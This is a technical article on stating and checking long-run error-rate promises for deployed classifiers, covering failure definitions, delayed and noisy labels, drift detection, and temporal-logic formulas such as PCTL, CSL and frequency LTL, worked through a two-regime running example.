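# Checking long-run error-rate guarantees for deployed classifiers with probabilistic temporal logic and statistical model checking

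## Background: a deployed classifier as a stream of successes and failures

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Once deployed, it receives inputs one after another with no planned end, and some of its decisions will be wrong. An operator who cannot rule out errors may still promise a rate, for example that in the long run at most 1% of decisions are wrong. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems against precise specifications, offers ways to state such a promise exactly and test whether it holds. Researchers began developing the probabilistic methods in the 1980s, mainly to prove randomised algorithms correct (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025). These methods suit network protocols better than they suit classifiers that learned their behaviour from data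 and take their inputs from the open world.

Safety classifiers for language models are a current example. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes an application that submits every prompt and response to a classifier, then passes or blocks the pair according to the verdict. A verdict is wrong when it conflicts with the deployer's written policy. The deployer commits to a minimum probability of a correct verdict, such as 99%, which is equivalent to a maximum error probability of 1%. Sandoval and Topcu treat the probability of a correct verdict as a function of time because the traffic shifts as usage evolves and attackers adapt.

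To check the error-rate guarantee, we need to know only whether each decision was a failure. Let xₜ = 1 if the decision on item t is wrong in the sense the requirement specifies, and xₜ = 0 if it is right. This gives a sequence of zeros with an occasional one. Deciding what counts as wrong and detecting when it has happened both take work, but we assume for now that xₜ is known for every item.

### Three quantities that share a name

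People use "error rate" for at least three quantities on such a stream. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) define all three for a sequence of coin tosses in which the coin may change between tosses. The definitions apply directly to a classifier if heads stands for a failure.

The observed share is the number of failures so far divided by the number of items so far, (x₁ + … + xₜ)/t. We can compute it from the marks without any assumptions. The current failure probability is the probability that the next item fails, given the conditions at that moment. We can't observe it directly, because each item is marked only 0 or 1. The long-run error rate is the limit of the observed share as t grows without bound, if that limit exists.

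A classifier's observed share of errors, its chance of error on the next item, and its long-run error rate can differ widely. Suppose a classifier has made 40 errors on 10,000 items, an observed share of 0.4%. If a batch of unusually difficult inputs has just begun, the classifier may have a 5% chance of getting the next item wrong. The long-run rate may differ from both figures, because it depends on how often such batches occur and how long they last.

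The promise concerns the limit, which no finite stretch of the stream affects. Even a thousand failures at the start would leave it unchanged. Cano and colleagues use this property to prove an impossibility result. Their example is a process that produces only tails up to some step k and only heads afterwards, where k may be any number or infinity. An observer who has seen only tails cannot tell whether the limiting frequency of heads is 0 or 1. Therefore no procedure can reliably bound the limit for every possible process, however long it watches. A record without failures is evidence about the long run only when combined with an assumption about how the process behaves.

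The limit may also not exist. If a classifier alternates between periods with 0.2% errors and periods with 5% errors, and each period is twice as long as the one before, its cumulative error rate swings forever between roughly 1.8% and 3.4%. Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, avoid this problem by using the lower limit (lim inf) of a frequency, which always exists.

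### Independence, stationarity and Markov chains

The simplest assumption is that every item fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The current failure probability is then p at every step, the long-run error rate is p on almost every path (a path is one possible complete history of the system), and the observed share of failures approaches p as the number of items grows. Ordinary test-set evaluation relies on this assumption. Prati and de Faria (2026) argue in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that data streams violate it, as well as the assumptions that labels arrive immediately and that every class appears in each evaluation sample.

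The picture contains two separate claims, independence and stationarity. Independence means that the outcome on one item gives no information about the outcome on another. Stationarity means that the statistical properties of the stream do not change over time. Either can fail while the other holds. If a classifier's failure probability rises slightly each month, its failures may be independent, but the stream is not stationary. A stream whose failures arrive in clusters, equally likely in every month, is stationary, but its outcomes are not independent.

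Even when a process is stationary, one stream may not reveal the average failure rate over all possible streams. Suppose an engineer tosses a fair coin at launch to choose between a version that fails on 0.2% of items and a version that fails on 5%. Before the toss, every item has a 2.6% probability of failure, and the process is stationary. But the failure rate in any one stream settles at either 0.2% or 5%, never at 2.6%. If a stationary process is also ergodic, the failure rate in a single long stream approaches the average over all streams.

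Markov chains are a middle option between assuming independence and assuming nothing. A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a lecture course at Oxford (Parker, 2011), gives an example with four states: start, try, fail and succeed. The system always moves from "start" to "try". From there it fails with probability 0.01, succeeds with probability 0.98, and otherwise stays in "try" for another step. After a failure or a success it returns to "start".

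The stationary distribution gives the share of time that the chain spends in each state in the long run. It is found by solving equations that set the probability of entering each state equal to the probability of leaving it, with the shares summing to one. In Parker's example, the chain spends about 33.6% of its steps in "try" and 0.34% in "fail". An operator could truthfully report a failure rate of 0.34% of steps or 1.01% of finished attempts (1 in 99), so the system meets a 1% bound only if the rate is measured per step.

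If a chain is finite and irreducible (every state can reach every other), the share of time it spends in each state converges to the stationary distribution from any starting state. The probability of being in a given state at step k also converges, unless the chain is periodic, like one that alternates forever between two states. Lecture notes from Stanford University show that an irreducible chain cannot be periodic if at least one state can follow itself.

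However, settling can take a long time. Cano and colleagues describe a process that rarely switches between two coins, one with a 0.9 probability of heads and one with 0.1. The long-run share of heads is one half, but an observer who assumes a single fixed coin would see a long run of mostly heads or mostly tails and confidently report a bias that is absent in the limit. A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs to come close to its stationary distribution from any start, and anyone who draws conclusions from a single stream needs some idea of it.

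### Calculating, sampling and monitoring

A temporal logic is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. The best known in verification is linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". It can express, for example, that whenever a signal arrives, the system eventually switches off. Forejt and Krčál point out that LTL cannot express that something happens sufficiently often. This is a serious gap for systems with random failures, where it is more natural to require that failures be infrequent than that they never occur. Probabilistic temporal logics add numerical bounds on the probability of an event or on a long-run share. For example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the requirement that a network be available at least 98% of the time in the long run, which has the same form as a guarantee about a classifier's long-run error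 rate.

There are three ways to test a requirement of this kind, and they start from different materials.

Probabilistic model checking takes a formula and a mathematical model, such as a Markov chain with all its transition probabilities. A program such as PRISM or Storm then calculates whether the formula holds in the model, or calculates a probability or long-run share. The result has no sampling error, but it is about the model and reflects the real classifier only through the numbers someone put into the model.

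Statistical model checking (SMC) needs only a source of runs, usually a simulator, together with the formula and a tolerated chance of error. It draws runs, checks the property on each, and uses statistical inference to return a verdict or an estimate with a stated confidence. *A survey of statistical model checking* (Agha and Palmskog, 2018) gives the example of a communication system in which the probability of having more than 5 messages in a queue within some time bound must stay below 0.01. The time bound matters because a simulated run has to end. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that SMC works particularly well for properties over a finite horizon, but a long-run error rate has no such horizon.

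Runtime monitoring uses the single stream of outcomes that the deployed system produces, without a model to calculate with or a supply of fresh runs. In the framework of Cano and colleagues, a monitor reads the outcomes so far and returns an interval that contains the quantity of interest with a stated probability, provided that the true process belongs to a class fixed in advance. Engineers use "monitoring" more loosely. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies of monitoring in production and notes that correct labels are often unavailable while the system runs, so operators track shifts in inputs and predictions as proxies for performance. An alarm from a proxy is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the error rate has risen.

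### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, or of correct answers given inputs. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) allows for drift by modeling the observation at step t as a draw from a distribution Pₜ that may differ at every step. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies drift by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y changes.

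In input drift, also known as covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. A screening service that opens in a new country may receive text in a style that was rare in its earlier inputs, although the correct verdict on any given text has not changed. The failure rate rises if the new inputs are of a kind the classifier often gets wrong, and may drop if they are of a kind it usually gets right.

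In class-share drift, or label shift, P(Y) changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Prati and de Faria stress that this alone can change the error rate of a fixed classifier. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, it fails on about 0.2% of all items. If an attack raises the harmful share to just under half, the classifier fails on 5% of all items, although its error rate within each class is unchanged.

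Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of correct labels for a given input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain cloudy patterns on a chest X-ray that were once labelled bacterial pneumonia but might, after 2020, be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia. The classifier still gives the same output for the same image, but that output is now a failure event instead of a success. A monitor that checks only inputs can't detect this change, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that finding such changes typically requires labelled data.

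The categories overlap. When an epidemic raises the share of sick patients, it also makes the same cough more likely to mean the disease, so the change in class shares also changes P(Y | X). The terminology also varies. Naveed and colleagues, for instance, use "label drift" to mean shifts in the model's own predictions rather than in the true classes.

### The running example

A screening classifier might, for example, receive inputs under two regimes, ordinary and degraded. After each item, the regime either stays the same or switches, with fixed probabilities.

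| Regime | Probability that a decision fails | Probability of switching after each item | Average length of a stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.001 | 1,000 items |
| Degraded | 5% | 0.01 | 100 items |

Failures are independent given the regime. The requirement is a long-run error rate of at most 1%. The error rate is well below that bound in the ordinary regime and well above it in the degraded regime, so whether the stream meets the requirement depends on the fraction of time it spends in each.

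The numbers are invented, but the structure is standard. Communications engineers call it the Gilbert-Elliott channel, which *Delay-Sensitive Communication over Fading Channel* (2013) describes as one of the simplest non-trivial channels with memory. The channel switches between a good state and a bad state according to a Markov chain, and each state has its own probability of corrupting a transmitted bit. *On the Queueing Behavior of Random Codes over a Gilbert-Elliot Erasure Channel* (2010) uses a variant that erases bits instead of flipping them, with erasures independent of one another given the state. For the classifier, a degraded regime might be an attack like the one above, in which almost half the traffic is harmful.

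The chain can switch from either regime to the other or stay where it is, so the long-run error rate exists and does not depend on the starting regime. A switch to the degraded regime is drift to someone who watches only a few hundred items, but the model already includes such switches as ordinary long-run behaviour. A guarantee calculated from the model may no longer hold if the four probabilities in the table change or if an unmodelled third regime appears.

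Anyone checking the 1% promise has to decide what counts as a failure event and how to obtain labels, and then write the requirement as a formula. The next step is to calculate the failure rate from a model or estimate it by simulation. The checker then has to allow for dependence between failures and for drift, monitor the live stream, and perhaps adjust the classifier to keep its average error within the bound. At each step, it matters which assumption the guarantee depends on. For instance, a calculation on the running example can be exact but still use four probabilities that, for a real classifier, someone would have to estimate from data.

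## Defining the failure event and obtaining labels

A promise of "at most 1% errors" does not specify which items the error rate is computed over. The classifier from the example of class-share drift misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. When 1% of the traffic is harmful, it is wrong on 0.2% of all items, 10% of harmful items, and 9.9% of the items it blocks. Of these rates, only the one over all items meets a 1% bound.

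The denominator also determines how the rate responds to drift. Class-share drift changes the rate over all items and, as Prati and de Faria point out, precision (here, the share of blocked items that are harmful), but not the error rates within each class. An engineer checking whether the classifier itself has got worse should therefore count misses per harmful item and false alarms per harmless item. An operator who is responsible for the total number of errors needs the rate over all items.

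Per-class rates are undefined when a class is absent. If 1% of items are harmful and they arrive independently, a window of 100 items contains no harmful items with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Some software then reports a zero, which looks like a collapse in performance. Absences are more common when items of a class arrive in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated bursty classes that made up about 8% of a stream, and 58% of 60-item windows contained no example of the class. The figure would be under 1% if items arrived independently.

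A deployer can also account for severity by counting only serious failures, or by giving each failure a weight between 0 and 1 and bounding the average weight. If a miss weighs 1 and a false alarm 0.1, the classifier above accumulates an average weight of 0.11 per 100 items.

Whether a classifier passes the check can depend on whether time is measured in days or in items. Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 items a day with 0.2% errors for nine days, then 11,000 items with 5% errors on the tenth. The average of the ten daily rates is 0.68%, but the classifier got 2.8% of all items wrong. In the running example, a failure event is any wrong decision, whether a miss or a false alarm, and the denominator is all items.

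### Labels that arrive late, selectively or never

Deciding whether a classifier failed on an item requires a label, meaning the correct answer for that item. Prati and de Faria use two quantities to describe when the label for item k is available. Δₖ is the label's delay, and Aₖ is 1 if anyone ever supplies the label. The label is available at time t if k + Δₖ ≤ t and Aₖ = 1.

A constant label delay doesn't harm an estimate of the long-run error rate, since every failure is eventually counted, but it hides the current failure probability. If labels in the running example arrive 500 items late, fewer than 1% of degraded spells last until their first label arrives. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports an experiment with delayed labels on mental-health data, using an alarm set to go off when precision dropped by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the classifier began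 to degrade when labels were immediate, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulated period.

Label delays are worse when their length depends on what the label turns out to be. If users appeal wrongful blocks within a day but misses are found only after months, the labels available at any moment contain too high a proportion of false alarms.

Some labels never arrive, often because of the classifier's decision. A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that in medicine, a system's recommendation may alter the outcome that would have served as the label. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient recovers, a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

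Prati and de Faria replace the missing labels with the classifier's own class probabilities, which they first calibrate on the labels that have arrived. This works only as well as the calibration. If nobody ever checks the items on the unlabelled side of the decision, the correction cannot be validated there.

### Estimating the rate from an audit

The remedy is to check a random sample of the items that would otherwise go unlabelled. Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 items, flags 2,000 and passes 98,000. Reviewers check every flagged item and find 100 wrong decisions. They also check a random 1% of the passed items (980) and find 5 wrong decisions.

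Each audited item represents 100 passed items, so the 5 failures in the audit represent about 500. Adding the 100 known failures gives about 600, or 0.6% of all items. Dividing the failures found by the items reviewed would overstate the failure rate at 3.5% (105/2,980), because flagged items are heavily over-represented among those reviewed.

The estimate is below 1%, but it depends largely on a count of 5 failures. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the 95% interval for the expected count is 1.62 to 11.67. Multiplying by 100 and adding the 100 known failures gives a total between 262 and 1,267, which corresponds to an error rate between about 0.26% and 1.27%. Because this interval includes 1%, the audit is too small to show whether the classifier meets the 1% bound. The upper limit would still be 1.02% if the audit were doubled and found 10 failures,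 but would fall to 0.92% if it were tripled and found 15.

This interval is valid for the batch even if failures come in clusters, because the randomness comes from the reviewers' choice of items. It would not be valid if they audited a run of consecutive items. It covers only these 100,000 items, and extending it to the long run requires an assumption about how the stream behaves.

Reviewers can estimate the error rate more precisely from the same number of labels by sampling more often where errors are likely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide a batch into groups and, within each group, sample more heavily from items that may be wrong according to a score such as the classifier's uncertainty. They then weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling, so an item with a tenth of its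 normal chance of selection counts ten times as much. The estimate is unbiased as long as every item that might be wrong has some chance of selection.

On a data set with 0.44% errors and a budget of 500 labels, their method was 6.3 times as efficient as simple random sampling, measured by mean squared error, which is roughly the gain from having 6.3 times as many random labels. The gain depends on the score. On a small breast cancer data set, importance sampling without the grouping did slightly worse than random sampling. High-confidence errors are the main danger because reviewers rarely select them and each one they find carries a large weight.

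### Correcting for a labeller that makes mistakes

So far the reviewers have been infallible. Suppose instead that the true error rate is 0.636%, and that a labeller catches 90% of failures but wrongly marks 1% of correct decisions as failures. The observed rate is

0.90 × 0.636% + 0.01 × 99.364% ≈ 1.57%.

Correct decisions are so much more common than failures that nearly two thirds of the decisions the labeller marks as failures are actually correct. As a result, a classifier that meets the bound appears to violate it.

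If we know the labeller's error rates, we can reverse the calculation. Let p be the observed rate, s the share of failures that the labeller catches, and f the share of correct decisions that it wrongly marks. Then

true rate = (p − f) / (s − f),

which gives (1.57% − 1%) / 0.89, or about 0.64%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a labeller that does little better than chance.

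When failures are rare, f must also be known very precisely. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 10 of 1,000 decisions known to be correct. The 95% interval for f then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected error rate could be anything from zero to 1.2%.

Published calibration sets are often smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments are similar, and calibrates it on 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 gave 3 false positives among the 94 dissimilar pairs. A set of this size may be enough for a common property, but it is too small to determine whether a 1% bound holds.

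The correction also assumes that the labeller's error rates stay constant, but they can drift even when the classifier doesn't change. If f rises from 1% to 1.5% while the true error rate stays at 0.636%, the old correction returns 1.19% and falsely indicates a breach. Missing a real breach is more dangerous. If the true rate rises to 1.2% while f falls to 0.5%, the observed rate is still 1.57% and the corrected rate is still about 0.64%. Someone has to keep checking the labeller against trusted answers, particularly after a change in the inputs, the policy or the labeller itself.

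### Detecting deterioration with few labels or none

Because labels are slow and expensive to obtain, researchers have looked for signs of deterioration in unlabelled data. The simplest approach is to estimate the error rate from the classifier's confidence scores. If it assigns 99% confidence to each of 1,000 decisions, the estimate is 10 errors. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that such estimates typically overstate performance when the relationship between inputs and correct labels changes, because the confidence scores are no longer calibrated.

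In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. They use labelled data to choose a threshold on the predicted error that separates high-error items from the rest, then track the share of live items above it. They raise an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the share of high-error items, which holds at all times simultaneously, exceeds the share in the labelled data by more than a set tolerance. The second model can be quite inaccurate because it only has to rank items roughly by error.

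The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the draws are independent and the low-error items that the second model wrongly flags do not become more common in deployment. On synthetic shifts across four data sets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data with natural shifts between states and years, 1.9% of its alarms were false, but it detected 48% of harmful shifts, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the error rate has not risen.

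*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which uses disagreement instead. The classifier's last layer represents a range of plausible models rather than a single one. The method repeatedly samples sets of alternative predictions on held-out data, each time recording the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's own decisions. It then calculates the same rate for a batch of live inputs and raises an alarm if the result is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values. The idea is that models that agree on familiar inputs will disagree where the classifier is unreliable.

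| Data set with known deterioration | Detected from 10 items | From 20 items | From 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (everyday images) | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results on heart disease varied widely between runs. The theory assumes that each batch contains independent draws and that the true labelling rule has not changed. Even under these assumptions, performance can deteriorate while the largest disagreement on live inputs is no greater than on the original ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance of detection in this case stays around the false-alarm level, however many items the method examines.

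Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026) try to estimate the new performance directly by reproducing an observed shift on older, labelled data. They distinguish changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, because the two can look identical. In their example, a music service records less listening activity. If customers really are listening less, more of them will cancel. If a fault has replaced activity counts with zeros, customers are no more likely to cancel than before, but the classifier receives wrong inputs. The method reweights the old data to match a population change, inserts any known pipeline faults, and scores the classifier on the result.

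With missing data in the cancellation task, assuming unchanged accuracy gave an average error of 13.5 percentage points. Reproducing both kinds of change cut this to 3.0 points. Even so, the lowest average error for accuracy on any task was 1.4 points, which is more than the error allowance in the running example. The method also depends on someone identifying the faults and on the reweighting capturing the relevant population change. In a twelve-week illustration where labels took 37 days to arrive, it missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

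A few fresh labels make stronger claims possible. In a betting test, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis.

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, use such a test to establish that an error rate is below a target. They average an AI judge's verdicts over many unlabelled items, then add the difference between the true result and the judge's verdict on a human-labelled item. On average, these differences cancel the judge's bias, so the test does not require knowing the judge's error rates. The test also adjusts the weight it gives the judge's verdicts. In a simulation, this weight settled near 0.9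 when the judge was right 99% of the time, and near zero when it was right 70% of the time. All items must be independent draws from one distribution, and a stream that switches between regimes does not meet this condition.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) describes a method that bets on a model's predictions. At each step, the method fits the model to a small labelled batch, applies it to unlabelled items, and compares the result with data generated under the hypothesis. In simulations with 15 labelled items per step, a true rate of 52% and a hypothesised rate of 50%, adding this bet to existing tests helped most when inputs and labels were weakly correlated.

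The test remains valid however poor the predictions are, provided that a particular distribution stays fixed. If the test is of an outcome's overall rate, the distribution of inputs given the outcome must stay fixed. When the outcome is a failure and the input is a judge's verdict, this requires the judge's error rates not to drift, which the Rogan–Gladen correction also assumes. If the test is of the outcome given the input, the distribution of inputs must stay fixed. Approximating the hypothesised distribution can also raise the false-alarm rate, and the bound on this increase grows as the test runs.

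### Drift that only labels can reveal

Input drift changes the unlabelled data, and class-share drift usually does too, so a detector can pick up these changes, but it needs further assumptions to tell whether the error rate has risen. Like a simple input monitor, these detectors cannot detect pure concept drift, which leaves P(X) unchanged, because confidence scores, predicted errors and disagreement rates all derive from the inputs. Under pure concept drift, any alarm that uses only unlabelled data is exactly as likely to go off as it would be without drift.

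A deployer can cause this kind of drift by tightening the written policy overnight. In the mental-health simulation, tests on the three most important input features also detected no shift while the classifier degraded.

A random audit can detect such a change if the reviewers apply the new policy. If the error rate doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%, reviewers auditing 1,000 items will find about 12 failures instead of 6. At the old rate, they would find 12 or more about 2% of the time.

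## Writing the requirement as a temporal-logic formula

An operator who promises that at most 1% of decisions fail in the long run can write the promise in several temporal logics, but the formulas do not all mean the same thing. They all use labels attached to the items or to the states of a model. The label *fail* holds wherever the decision is wrong, and labels such as *harmful* or *blocked* can record other facts. In the running example, each state combines a regime with an outcome, so the Markov chain has four states, and *fail* holds in two of them.

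### Bounding the probability of a path

Hansson and Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994. It has two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false in a state, and path formulas are true or false of a path. The main path formulas are X φ (φ holds in the next state), φ₁ U φ₂ (φ₂ holds eventually, and φ₁ holds until then) and φ₁ U≤k φ₂ (the same within k steps). The operator P turns a path formula into a state formula by bounding its probability. Course slides from PRISM give the example

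send → P≥0.95[true U≤10 deliver],

which requires that every message sent has at least a 95% chance of arriving within 10 steps.

The closest PCTL formula to the operator's promise is P≤0.01[X fail], which is true in a state if the next decision fails with probability at most 1%. It does not directly bound the long-run error rate. In the running example, the next item fails with probability 0.2% after an item in the ordinary regime and 4.95% after one in the degraded regime, so the formula is true in the two ordinary states and false in the two degraded ones. If it were true in every reachable state, the long-run error rate would be at most 1% on almost every path. The running example does not meet this stricter condition, although its long-run error rate is about 0.64%.

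The until operator does not help either, because P≤0.01[true U fail] bounds the probability that any failure ever happens. In the running example that probability is 1, and it would still be 1 if the error rate were a hundred times lower. In *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking*, Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2011) point out that PCTL cannot express how often a property holds along a path, for example that it holds at more than 80% of time points.

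### Expected rate and rate on each path

Continuous stochastic logic (CSL), a relative of PCTL for chains that move in continuous time, adds a steady-state operator S. The formula S≤p[φ] bounds the long-run probability of being in a state where φ holds. PRISM has the same operator and can also return the value itself. For example, S=?[num_sensors ≥ min] asks for the long-run probability that enough sensors are working. The classifier's requirement becomes

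S≤0.01[fail].

On an irreducible chain such as the running example, the S formula expresses what the operator meant, because the long-run share of failures is the same on almost every path. On other chains, S bounds only the expected value of that share, as Tomita and colleagues note.

Suppose a deployment settles for good at a 0.2% error rate with probability 0.9, and at 5% with probability 0.1, perhaps because of a configuration fault that nobody corrects. Each outcome is a bottom component of the chain, meaning a set of states that can all reach each other and that the chain never leaves once inside. The expected long-run rate is

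0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%,

so S≤0.01[fail] is true at launch. Yet one deployment in ten runs at five times the promised error rate for ever.

A low expected rate only loosely limits how many deployments can break the bound. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the long-run rate exceeds 1% is at most the expected rate divided by 1%. An expected rate of 0.68% therefore guarantees only that no more than 68% of deployments break the bound. To guarantee no more than 5% using the expected rate alone, the operator would need an expected rate of 0.05%.

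Long-run average reward has the same limitation. A reward structure gives each state a number. If failures get 1 and successes get 0, the long-run average reward per item, also called the mean payoff, is the long-run error rate. Rewards are more flexible than S because they can weight failures by severity. But PRISM's reward properties concern expected values, so the deployment that settles at 5% one time in ten would also satisfy them.

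A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which a controller picks an action at each step, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state. For these processes, *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) names the two readings expectation objectives, which concern the expected long-run average, and satisfaction objectives, which concern the probability that the average on a single path stays within a bound. A vendor that pays for every error across a thousand installations may reasonably use the expected rate, because it is interested in many instances of the system together. A hospital that runs one installation is interested in that particular execution, so it needs a bound on its own path.

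*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines the two by optimising the expected average subject to a guarantee on individual paths. Suppose the vendor can choose between the launch procedure above and a cautious one that always settles at 0.9%, and wants the lowest expected rate at which at least 95% of deployments keep to 1%. The launch procedure alone breaks the bound too often. If the vendor tosses a fair coin before each launch to choose between the procedures, 5% of deployments break the bound and the expected rate is 0.79%, lower than the 0.9% from always using the cautious one.

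### Frequency LTL

To bound the rate on each path, the frequency has to be part of the path formula. Forejt and Krčál do this in frequency LTL, which adds an operator G^p to the usual operators of LTL. In LTL, G φ means that φ holds at every position. G^p φ relaxes this to a share p of positions, and is true on a path if

lim inf (number of positions i < n at which φ holds) / n ≥ p, as n → ∞.

The lower limit (lim inf) is the lowest level to which the running share keeps returning, or comes arbitrarily close, however far along the path we look. The promise becomes

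P≥1[G^0.99 ¬fail],

which says that on almost every path at least 99% of decisions are right in the long run. The deployment that may settle at 5% satisfies G^0.99 ¬fail with probability 0.9, so this formula is false. An operator who can tolerate some bad deployments could lower the outer bound. P≥0.9 would be true, and P≥0.95 would be false. The two numbers do separate jobs: 0.99 is a share of decisions within one deployment, and 0.9 or 0.95 is a share of deployments.

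Even G^1 is weaker than G. If the classifier fails on items 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it fails infinitely often, but the share of failures tends to zero, so G^1 ¬fail is true on this path although G ¬fail is false.

G^p also allows φ to be any formula of the logic, so a failure event can span several items. Suppose a deployer cares only about two failures in a row and wants such pairs to start at no more than 0.1% of positions. The requirement is G^0.999 ¬(fail ∧ X fail). In the running example, such pairs start at about 0.023% of positions, so the requirement holds.

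CSL cannot state this directly, because S accepts only state formulas and X fail would have to go inside a P operator. The nearest attempt is

S≤0.001[fail ∧ P≥0.01[X fail] ].

This counts every failure after which another is fairly likely, whether or not one follows. In the running example, that includes all failures in the degraded regime, which make up 0.45% of all items, so the formula is false. According to Forejt and Krčál, the main difference between the approaches is that CSL evaluates each temporal subformula in a state, while frequency LTL evaluates the whole formula on a single path.

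### When the running rate never converges

Suppose that, as in the earlier example without a limit, the first period of a stream has 1,000 items and each later period is twice as long as the one before. In odd-numbered periods 0.2% of items fail, and in even-numbered periods 2% fail.

| Items at the end of the period | Failures so far | Running error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% |
| 3,000 | 42 | 1.40% |
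| 7,000 | 50 | 0.71% |
| 15,000 | 210 | 1.40% |
| 31,000 | 242 | 0.78% |
| 63,000 | 882 | 1.40% |
| 127,000 | 1,010 | 0.80% |

Each period is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so it always moves the average back. The running error rate has a lower limit of 0.8% and an upper limit of 1.4%, with the promised 1% between them.

G^0.99 ¬fail is false on this stream because the share of correct decisions keeps falling back to 98.6%. The formula requires the lower limit of that share to be at least 99%, which is equivalent to requiring the upper limit of the share of failures to be at most 1%, so it is strict in the way an operator's customers would want.

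Negation can remove this strictness unnoticed. Someone might write the promise as ¬G^0.01 fail, meaning "it is not the case that at least 1% of decisions fail". This formula is true on the same stream, because G^0.01 fail requires the lower limit of the error rate to be at least 1%, and here it is 0.8%. The negated version therefore passes any classifier whose running error rate keeps dropping below some fixed level below 1%, no matter how high it rises in between.

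The negation of the correct formula, ¬G^0.99 ¬fail, is also easy to misread. It means that the promise is broken, but not that the error rate stays above 1% in the long run. On this stream, the error rate is above 1% at the end of every second period and below 1% at the end of the others.

If the running rate converges, G^0.99 ¬fail and ¬G^0.01 fail differ only when the rate is exactly 1%, which the first allows and the second does not. On a finite Markov chain with fixed probabilities, the rate converges on almost every path. It may not converge if an attacker makes each campaign twice as long as the last, or if a controller adapts its behaviour without limit. Forejt and Krčál show that a controller may need infinite memory even for simple requirements. In their example, a network service must go down for maintenance infinitely often yet handle queries correctly with frequency 1. The controller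 can achieve this only by scheduling maintenance less and less often.

Other logics make the choice of limit more explicit. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) describes Mean-Payoff Temporal Logic, which assigns rewards when subformulas are true and can bound either the lower or the upper limit of the average reward. In the probabilistic frequency temporal logic (PFTL) of Tomita and colleagues, the frequency operator Q uses the upper limit for an upper bound and the lower limit for a lower bound. Q≤0.01 fail therefore states the promise directly, and it has the same truth value as G^0.99 ¬fail on every path.

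Negation needs the same care in PFTL. The formula ¬Q≤0.01 fail requires the upper limit to exceed 1%, while Q>0.01 fail requires the lower limit to exceed 1%. Only the negated formula is true on the stream above. PFTL can also describe failure to converge. The formula ¬Q>0.009 fail ∧ ¬Q<0.013 fail is true only if the lower limit is at most 0.9% and the upper limit is at least 1.3%.

Tomita and colleagues mention an alternative, "stable" reading of Q, in which the running share must stay within the bound at every step from some point on. The two readings can differ when a classifier's long-run failure rate equals the bound. For example, if failures are independent with probability 1%, the running share of failures converges to 1% but rises above it infinitely often on almost every path. On those paths, "at most 1%" is true under the limit reading and false under the stable one.

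### Conditions and windows

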